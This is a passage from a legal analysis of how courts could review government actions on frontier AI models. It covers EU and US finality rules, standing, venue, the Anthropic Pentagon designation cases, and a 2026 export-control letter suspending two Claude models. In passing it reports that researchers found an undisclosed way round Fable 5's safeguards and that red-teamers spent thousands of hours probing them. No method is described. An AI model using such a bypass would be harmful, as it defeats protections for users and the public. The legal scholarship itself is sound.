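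EU law does not normally treat an institution's silence as a decision. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Commission v Greencore* (2004) that silence is an implied refusal only if a specific provision makes it one. Otherwise, the person affected must formally call on the institution to act, and can sue for failure to act if it has not defined its position within two months. A developer that sends the AI Office a model report and hears nothing has therefore received neither an approval nor a refusal.

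### How a medicine's opinion and decision fit together

In EU medicines law, a court can review an expert assessment when it reviews the decision that relies on it. A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's committee of experts examines the evidence and adopts an opinion, which the company can ask to have re-examined. The opinion then goes to the Commission, which consults the member states and issues the decision. The Commission usually follows the opinion but can depart from it if it explains why.

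A company cannot normally have a negative opinion annulled separately. Once the Commission has refused authorisation, the company can challenge the refusal and argue that the opinion behind it was defective. In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), several companies challenged Commission decisions withdrawing certain slimming drugs from the market. The court said it would not replace the experts' scientific judgement with its own, but would check whether their opinion gave reasons and linked the evidence comprehensibly to the conclusion. The experts had judged the drugs more favourably a few years earlier, and no new scientific evidence justified the change. The court annulled the withdrawals, mainly because the Commission had lacked the power to order them.

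A decision can also be defective because of who gave the advice behind it. In *D & A Pharma v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal to authorise Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence. One of the experts consulted during the re-examination had links to a competing product, which was enough to invalidate the opinion and the refusal based on it.

This arrangement would suit an AI law that separates testers from the body that decides. The testers could work without defending each draft in court, and a developer could still challenge a faulty test once it had affected a decision. For this to work, the testers' report has to be in the record, and the deciding body has to state how far it relied on the report.

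### Seven acts in an AI review

The table applies these rules to steps that a developer might meet. The first six are American and the last is European.

| Act | Final enough to challenge? | Main reason | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report by CAISI | No | The developer remains free to release the model | Settled for purely advisory reports; no ruling on AI |
| Designation as a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409 | Probably not | Taking part is voluntary, so no duty follows | Inference |
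| Informal request to delay a launch | Probably not | The developer may lawfully refuse | Inference; a threat could change the answer |
| Is-informed letter | Probably final, but the APA route is closed | It creates a duty to get a licence; the export statute excludes APA review | Finality is inference; the exclusion is in the statute |
| Refusal of a licence | Yes | It ends the application | Settled; the same exclusion covers export licences |
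| Temporary stop order | Probably | The company must obey it while it lasts | Inference from other temporary orders |
| Demand by the EU's AI Office | Probably | The provider can be liable to a fine for ignoring it | Inference from competition law |

A test report can do serious commercial damage and still have no legal consequences. In 1993 the EPA published a report classifying second-hand tobacco smoke as a cause of cancer, and many places then restricted smoking. A federal appeals court held in *Flue-Cured Tobacco v. EPA* (2002) that the tobacco industry could not challenge the report under the APA, because any harm came from how other people reacted to it. Courts would probably treat a poor CAISI result that drove away a developer's customers the same way.

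The answer on designation would change if a statute attached duties to it. For example, when the European Commission designates a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, the provider takes on extra duties under the AI Act, which distinctly changes its legal position. The EU's General Court has already heard a challenge to a comparable designation. In 2024 it rejected a case brought by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, against its designation as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act.

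An **informal request**, like the one OpenAI received before it launched GPT-5.6, is hard to challenge under the APA because it creates no duty and because a White House office that only advises and assists the president is generally not an agency under that law. If officials back the request with a threat, the developer may have a separate First Amendment claim. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors "advice" about objectionable titles, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. The developer would have to show that the officials went beyond persuasion and that releasing a model is speech, which courts have not settled.

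In an **is-informed letter**, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Anthropic received one in June 2026. Once the letter arrives, exporting the item without a licence is an offence, so the letter seems to meet both conditions for finality in *Bennett*. But even a final decision of this kind is very difficult to review, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 excludes decisions made under it from the APA's provisions on judicial review. A company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is usually harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable.

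A **temporary stop order** can be final enough to challenge even while the agency is still investigating. In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the EPA's 90-day suspension of a pollution rule before the agency had finished reconsidering the rule, because the suspension itself changed what companies had to do. In Europe, the Court of Justice said in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980) that interim measures in competition cases must take a form that people can challenge. A 45-day order under the FRONTIER Act would probably count as final on this reasoning, though the bill could avoid a dispute by stating that such orders are final.

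Whether a provider can challenge an **AI Office demand** depends on what the demand contains. An invitation to discuss a possible risk is a preparatory act. A formal request for test results is different, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a decision requiring a cement company to supply information, because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. An instruction to withdraw a model would affect the provider's position even more clearly. But the Act describes these measures as requests, so the Commission might argue that a provider can challenge only the later fine.

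### How early should review come?

Waiting for a final decision can harm a company more than the decision itself. In 2013 the FTC issued a complaint against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, about the security of patients' data. LabMD argued that the complaint had in effect already settled the outcome. The Eleventh Circuit (2015) applied the two conditions from *Bennett* and held that neither the complaint nor an order in the same proceeding was final. By then the laboratory had stopped testing samples, which it blamed on the case. In 2018, four years after LabMD closed its business, the same court overturned the FTC's eventual order as too vague to enforce.

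A frontier model loses value faster than a laboratory does. If a competitor launches something better after six months, a court judgment after twelve months gives the developer little beyond a useful precedent. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn more generally that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and they advise regulators to specify what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. A law that did this would also make it easier to tell when a refusal had taken something from the developer.

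Allowing appeals before a safety review is finished can delay it considerably. Suppose a 30-day review has five steps, the law allows an appeal against each one, and the review pauses for six weeks during each appeal. The review would then take 240 days. Developers waiting for permission would seldom want that delay, but a competitor might, and so might a developer whose model was already on sale and under investigation, since every appeal would postpone a possible stop order. Judges would also be ruling on unfinished tests that the agency might have corrected the following week.

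The best compromise is to let people challenge a step early if a later judgment could not repair the harm. An order to hand over a model's weights qualifies, because nobody can make the recipients forget what they have learned, and so does an order to take a model off the market. Challenges to requests for ordinary documents, to draft findings and to most test reports can wait for the final decision, as long as the agency has a firm deadline for making it. The law should also let the rest of the review continue while a court considers an early challenge, so that a dispute over who may copy the weights does not delay a biology test that needs no copy.

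## Who may sue, where, how soon, and what a court can do

Even a final decision can go unreviewed if the challenger has no right to sue, picks the wrong court or misses the deadline. Congress can settle these points in the statute that creates the approval. If it doesn't, general rules apply, and they make it much easier to challenge a refusal than an approval.

### Whose injury counts

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a current or imminent concrete injury that the challenged decision causes and a court order can remedy. A developer easily meets this test when an agency refuses to approve its model, but outsiders often fail it.

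In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion lacked standing to challenge two FDA decisions that had made the drug mifepristone easier to obtain. None of them prescribed or used it. The doctors feared having to treat patients with complications against their conscience, but federal law already let them refuse. The associations had spent money on studies and petitions, but the Court held that this did not give them standing. As the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) explains, a plaintiff who challenges the regulation of others must show that third parties will predictably react in a way that injures the plaintiff.

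If a medicines agency approved the pharmacists' model, a safety group would not gain standing to sue by spending $200,000 on testing it and campaigning against it. The group would have a stronger claim to standing if it had a member whose child takes one of the medicines concerned and whose pharmacy uses the model. A small risk can be enough if the group can estimate it. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group sue because an expert calculated that two to four of its nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer as a result of an EPA rule. A group worried about a catastrophe that has never happened would struggle to produce such an estimate.

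A statute can narrow the right to sue further. In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, licensed a private storage site for spent nuclear fuel in western Texas. The state objected, but under the relevant law only a "party" to the licensing proceeding could go to court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Texas was not a party because it had only sent comments, according to SCOTUSblog's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* reports that the NRC refused an application to join the proceeding from Fasken, a local landowner, and that Fasken lost a separate appeal against the refusal.

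Under a law of this kind, a city that objects to an AI release would therefore have to apply to join the review at the start. If the review is confidential, as the government's reviews of frontier models have been, the city may not know that the review has begun. If a law keeps reviews secret and lets only parties sue, then in practice only the developer could go to court.

Two days after the Texas case, the Court decided *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* (2025), on a law with broader wording. The FDA had refused to authorise a company's menthol e-cigarettes, and the law let "any person adversely affected" challenge the refusal. The Court held, seven to two, that this included shops that would have sold the e-cigarettes. If an AI statute used the same words, a hospital that had planned to buy a refused model could sue even if the developer chose not to, to stay on good terms with the agency.

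| Who wants to sue | Over a refusal | Over an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Over conditions that burden it |
| Customer | Probably, if the refusal costs it money and the statute doesn't limit review to parties | Only if the model is likely to harm it |
| Rival | Hardly ever, since it gains | Lost sales are an injury, but the statute must also arguably protect that interest |
| City | As a customer | If it can show a likely cost, such as damage to its own computers |
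| Safety group | Rarely has a reason to | Usually only through a member who faces a concrete harm |

These limits apply in federal courts, but state courts have their own rules, which is partly why San Francisco could contest the robotaxi permits. In the EU's courts, people challenging a decision that is not addressed to them normally have to show that it concerns them directly and individually. Since *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), this has required something that sets them apart from everyone else, so campaign groups usually lose.

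### Internal appeals and time limits

Many agencies offer an internal appeal, which a plaintiff sometimes has to use before suing. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the US housing department had barred a property developer from its programmes for 18 months. He sued without asking for the further review the department offered, and the Supreme Court allowed it. In cases under the APA, a court can insist on an internal appeal only if a statute requires one, or if an agency rule requires one and suspends the decision during the appeal.

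Because of that second condition, if an agency's own rule required developers to appeal a stop order internally, the model would stay on sale during the appeal, which would defeat the order's purpose. Congress can avoid this by putting the appeal requirement in the statute. It should also set a short deadline for the agency to decide the appeal, since a developer with a suspended model can't wait six months before going to court.

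If no other limit applies, a plaintiff has six years to sue a federal agency. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a truck stop in North Dakota that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The Supreme Court held that the six years start when the agency's action injures the plaintiff, so the truck stop had sued in time. On this reasoning, a company founded in 2034 could challenge an AI testing rule from 2027.

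Many statutes set much shorter limits. The procurement law in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives a supplier 60 days from notification. For a decision that arrives on 1 March 2027, the last days to sue would be:

| Limit | Last day |
|---|---|
| 30 days, as for refused tobacco products | 31 March 2027 |
| 60 days, as for supply-chain exclusions | 30 April 2027 |
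| EU courts: two months, plus ten days for distance | 11 May 2027 |
| General US rule: six years from injury | 1 March 2033 |

A limit of about 60 days for challenging a model's approval is suitable because customers soon build their own products on the model. But the period should start when the agency publishes the decision. If it started with a notice sent only to the developer, everyone else could lose the right to sue before learning of the decision.

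### One named court or many

Unless a statute names a court, a plaintiff takes an APA case to one of the 94 federal district courts, and can often choose among several. R.J. Reynolds Vapor is based in North Carolina, but it sued with a Texas retailer and a Mississippi trade association in the appeals court that covers both of their states, which had been more sympathetic to e-cigarette companies. The Supreme Court did not decide whether each plaintiff needed its own link to that region. Giving more people the right to sue can therefore give a developer more courts to choose from.

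Congress can instead send every challenge to one appeals court. This removes a stage of litigation and produces one answer, but a mistake by three judges binds everybody until the full court or the Supreme Court corrects it. One court seems the better choice for frontier models because they lose value quickly. This arrangement works only if all challenges to the same conduct go to that court.

### Two designations of one company

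The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which went to two courts, was about what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy and use. Anthropic needed no approval to release Claude and could keep selling it to other customers. Neither court decided whether a model was safe to release.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. In early March Hegseth formally designated it as one under two statutes, sections 4713 and 3252. A designation under section 4713 can be challenged only in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic challenged that one there. Section 3252 has no such limit, and Anthropic challenged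 the other designation in a district court in California. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Request for a pause | Granted after 17 days | Refused after 30 days |
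| Judgment | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, not at open insistence on contract terms. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Michael was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and a regulation assigned the risk assessment to a different under secretary. The day after the designation became final, he emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the Pentagon had retaliated against protected speech and given the company no chance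 to respond beforehand.

The D.C. Circuit majority read section 4713 more broadly. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges held that training a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" it, whatever the supplier's motive. They accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely without examining each use separately, and that it could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards because it had needed to act quickly. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

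The statutory definitions explain only part of the difference. Both courts applied the same Constitution to largely the same events, but they disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. They also treated procedural failings differently. Lin thought a proper procedure might have changed Hegseth's mind. The majority in Washington found that it would not have, according to the rehearing petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

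Contractors must still follow the section 4713 restrictions even though Anthropic won a permanent injunction in California, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The government "only had to win once", as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

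Naming a single court also did not prevent arguments about which acts it could review. In April the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address whether it had jurisdiction, because the statute covers only "covered procurement actions" and it was unclear whether the Pentagon had taken one yet. An AI statute could avoid both problems by having one court hear every challenge to a release decision or to any other federal measure based on the same findings.

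### Pausing, annulling and sending back

A court can pause a decision while it considers the case. Federal judges ask whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that can't be repaired later, whether a pause would harm the other side and what the public interest requires. Lost revenue doesn't usually count as irreparable, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that some of Anthropic's losses were, because the company couldn't recover them from the government if it won. The court still refused a pause, because pausing the decision would have forced the military to keep using an unwanted supplier during a conflict, but it sped up the case. The judgment came 200 days after Anthropic filed, longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had set for removing the company's products.

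The effect of pausing a decision about an AI release depends on what was decided. Pausing a stop order puts the model back on sale. Pausing a refusal achieves little, because the model still has no approval. Pausing an approval protects the public only if the developer hasn't yet published the weights. A law could therefore make approvals to publish weights take effect after ten days, so that an objector has time to go to court. Similarly, under EU procurement law, a public body that has chosen a supplier must usually wait at least ten days before signing the contract, so that losing bidders can challenge the choice.

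If the challenger wins, the court normally annuls the decision and sends the matter back to the agency. It does not approve the model itself. If an agency refused the pharmacists' model because it misread the results for children, and the court annulled that refusal, the agency would have to reconsider. It could refuse again if it found a sound reason.

A court can also send a decision back without annulling it, so that it stays in force while the agency corrects it. Judges weigh how serious the errors are against the disruption that annulment would cause. The D.C. Circuit did this in 2026 with the designation of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, because it had found only procedural errors. The government asked for the same treatment in California, but Lin refused because the Pentagon had also violated the statute's substantive requirements, and five months under her preliminary injunction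 had caused no harm that the government could identify. She also decided to issue a permanent injunction, because annulling the designation would not have stopped agencies from carrying out the president's order. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to buy from other companies.

When a court sends a decision back to the agency without annulling it, the result can feel like a defeat to the developer. If the agency failed to explain a stop order, the model stays off the market until the agency explains it. A statute could make the order lapse if the agency does not do so within 30 days.

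In the EU, challenging a decision in court does not suspend it, and a judge will suspend it only if the matter is urgent. In February 2024, the General Court refused to suspend ByteDance's designation as a gatekeeper because the company had not shown urgency.

### When the agency withdraws its decision

A federal court decides only live disputes. If an agency lifts a stop order before judgment, the developer's case may become moot, meaning the court dismisses it because a ruling would no longer give the developer anything useful. An agency that expects to lose therefore has a reason to withdraw the order, which leaves the developer with no ruling to rely on if the agency issues another.

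If the government stops the challenged conduct during a lawsuit, it can have the case dismissed as moot only by showing that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to happen again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials took a man off the No Fly List while his lawsuit was under way and declared that they would not put him back on it based on the information they then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because they might still put him back on the list for the same reasons as before. In the California case, Lin noted that the government was still defending its actions and had declined to accept an order against repeating them.

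Another exception covers measures that end too quickly for a court to review, if the same plaintiff is likely to face one again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court treated two years as too short for review. A 45-day stop order would easily be short enough. The developer would still have to show that it could reasonably expect another order, which should be easier for a company that releases a new model every few months than for one with a single product.

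### Suing over a release that nobody approved

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. No agency had approved these companies' models, so the court had no public decision to annul and no record to examine. The plaintiffs rely on section 17200, California's law against unfair business practices. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of violating state policy on safe frontier AI, creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computers.

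The nonprofits want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying a system more capable than its own best current model. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that existing products would stay available. The limit would differ for each company, so a developer a year behind could not release a model as good as one its competitor already sold, even though releasing it might add little danger. The judge would also have to decide how to measure capability and whether an unreleased model counts as a company's current best.

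Private plaintiffs can sue under section 17200 only if they have lost money or property. According to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, these groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work. That argument would probably fail in federal court after the mifepristone case. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue over staff time spent countering an insurer's policy, as long as that work was not part of the lawsuit. The nonprofits therefore have a reasonable chance of meeting the requirement.

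The developers can also argue that California already chose its policy in SB 53, which lets them release models without the state's approval. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), plaintiffs can't use the unfair competition law against conduct that the legislature has permitted, but the legislature's failure to forbid something does not count as permission. SB 53 does not declare a model lawful once its developer publishes the report, so this defence may fail.

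A bigger obstacle is that California judges can decline to issue an order that would make them manage complex economic policy. OpenAI made a related argument in an earlier federal case in Hawaii, calling AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's essay, Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The Hugging Face break-in and the companies' own warnings give the nonprofits good evidence that the risk is serious. Two days before the suit, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But the judge would still need a legal reason to forbid the next model, and a way to tell when the companies had done enough for the order to end.

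State attorneys general have asked for orders that a judge could supervise more easily. In September Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October eight states sued OpenAI, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Under the reasoning in *Fikre*, OpenAI's September pause in training would not make Florida's case moot, because the company plans to resume once it has more safeguards.

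## A case from June 2026: the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a letter that used export law to restrict two models Anthropic had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Neither release had needed anyone's permission. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide for more than two weeks. The letter had much the same effect as the judge's order that the plaintiffs in San Francisco and Florida need to stop a developer.

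### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

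Officials then learned of a report that researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

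Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans the letter did not cover. UK AISI, which was still evaluating the models, also lost access.

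On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick wrote that he had found the safeguards adequate to let organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted. OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 the same day.

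Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless requests. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have access.

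### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most licence requirements appear in published regulations, but an is-informed letter imposes one on a single company, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. The government does not publish these letters, but Bloomberg obtained the Anthropic letter and published it on 16 June.

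Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

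Neither provision fits the letter well. Section 4817(b)(1), as reproduced by LegalFix, mentions "informing a person that a license is required", but it applies to technology that the government has already identified through a process that includes a public comment period. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the required process (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

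Section 744.22 concerns only certain countries. The text on the BIS website names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few others under especially strict controls, but Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians and Britons. The department could argue that a wide restriction on the public model is justified because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere. That argument is much weaker for restricting a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff.

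### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers called the letter new mainly because it treated remote use of a model as an export. Sending Fable 5's weights to Toronto would export the model itself, but a customer there who types in a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown points out that under BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

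The department also needed a legal theory that covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a user who sees only a model's answers has received the technology behind them. The essay considers a possible reply based on distillation, in which a rival copies some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

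The department's best argument is that some of the model's answers count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this definition arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out cyberattacks. On that theory, though, only those answers should need a licence, and the letter also blocked harmless uses, such as a French accountant asking about a spreadsheet. To justify a complete ban, the department would have had to show that Fable 5's filters could not reliably separate dangerous requests from the rest, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

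### What a challenger would have faced

The letter was probably final, but section 4821(a) of the Act, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, rules out the usual kind of challenge. It exempts decisions under the Act's export control part from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rules on public comment, formal hearings and court review. One exception preserves formal hearings for civil penalties, so Anthropic would have had a right to a hearing before the department fined it for disobeying the letter, but not before it received the letter.

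A company can still claim that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. The leading decision is the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle charges that it helped with 53 unlicensed exports, then sued to challenge the department's power to punish a carrier that had not known it was helping. The court agreed that the exclusion does not bar such claims, but it ruled against FedEx. To win, FedEx had to show that the department had plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the statute would not be enough. The court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

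The FedEx ruling may also explain why Anthropic did not try a partial shutdown. The department can punish some export violations without proving that a company knew about them, so missing even a few foreign users might have been expensive.

Eleven days later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). The department had put a Chinese textile company on its export blacklist over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. The company argued that the Act did not allow a listing for human rights abuses, and pointed to a bill in Congress that would have expressly added them as a ground. The judges refused to treat an unenacted bill as a clear limit on the department's existing power. The Remote Access Security Act probably wouldn't help a challenger to Lutnick's letter either. The judges also deferred to the executive on national security,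 and relied on a clause that lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the Act unless the law prohibits it.

Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. The trial court in the FedEx case considered the company's due process argument and rejected it on the merits. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled for a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site. The statute barred review of the president's decision, but the court held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, which Anthropic could also have requested.

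| Argument against the letter | Open to a challenger? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was arbitrary or lacked reasons | Not under the Administrative Procedure Act | Section 4821(a) excludes it |
| Using a hosted model is not an export | Yes | The Act must set a clear limit, and judges defer on security |
| The department skipped the process for emerging technology | Yes | The Secretary can fall back on his other powers |
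| The letter reached beyond the countries in section 744.22 | Doubtful | The court questioned whether breaking a regulation is enough |
| Anthropic had no chance to respond | Yes, under the Constitution | Urgency may justify hearing the company afterwards |
| The letter punished Anthropic for its views | Yes, under the First Amendment | The company would have to prove the motive |

There was some evidence of a retaliatory motive. Rozenshtein reports that the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But Hegseth did not sign the letter, and officials had received a security report that could explain the letter without such a motive.

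### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated over the letter instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion is based in San José and makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the licence requirement covered them directly. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

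According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act and the law on emergency economic powers. It asked the court to annul the order and to issue a preliminary injunction against enforcing it. Legion could easily show injury because it had paid for a model that its staff could no longer use. Its claim under the Administrative Procedure Act was weak because of section 4821(a), so the case would have depended mostly on whether remote use is clearly outside the export statute.

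The partial relief of 26 June did not help Legion, which used Fable 5. Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls, and by the end of July Legion had dropped the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question. Because Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the controls, Legion could have argued that the case was not moot, but a small company had little reason to keep paying for a lawsuit once its software worked again.

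Even a fast court would probably have acted only after the controls ended. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the California judge granted a pause 17 days after the company filed. At that speed, Legion would have had its pause on 10 July, ten days after the controls ended. If Anthropic had sued on Monday 15 June, it would have had one on 2 July, two days after they ended.

### The case for speed and secrecy

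Rozenshtein summarises the administration's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. According to Sacks, a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the weakness, and officials asked the company to repair it or withdraw the model. He said the company refused, and the government reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort. Anthropic disputes how serious the weakness was. In its statement of 12 June, it called the episode a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence.

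If Sacks is right about how dangerous the weakness was, speed was essential. Attackers could have used it at any time, and a public comment period would have taken months. They could also have learned what to try from any published details. An official who receives a credible warning on a Friday afternoon can reasonably act before checking every part of it, particularly when the model runs on the developer's computers and the developer can restore access as soon as the danger has passed.

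These reasons support a private order lasting a few days. They do not explain why the letter gave Anthropic no specific details, and a company can hardly repair a weakness without knowing what it is. They also do not justify shutting out Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that some of them might have been the researchers best able to fix the problem.

### How the procedure worked

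At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had considered too weak. He was entitled to weigh the risk differently, but he has not explained why in any public document. It is unclear whether CAISI examined the reported weakness before he signed.

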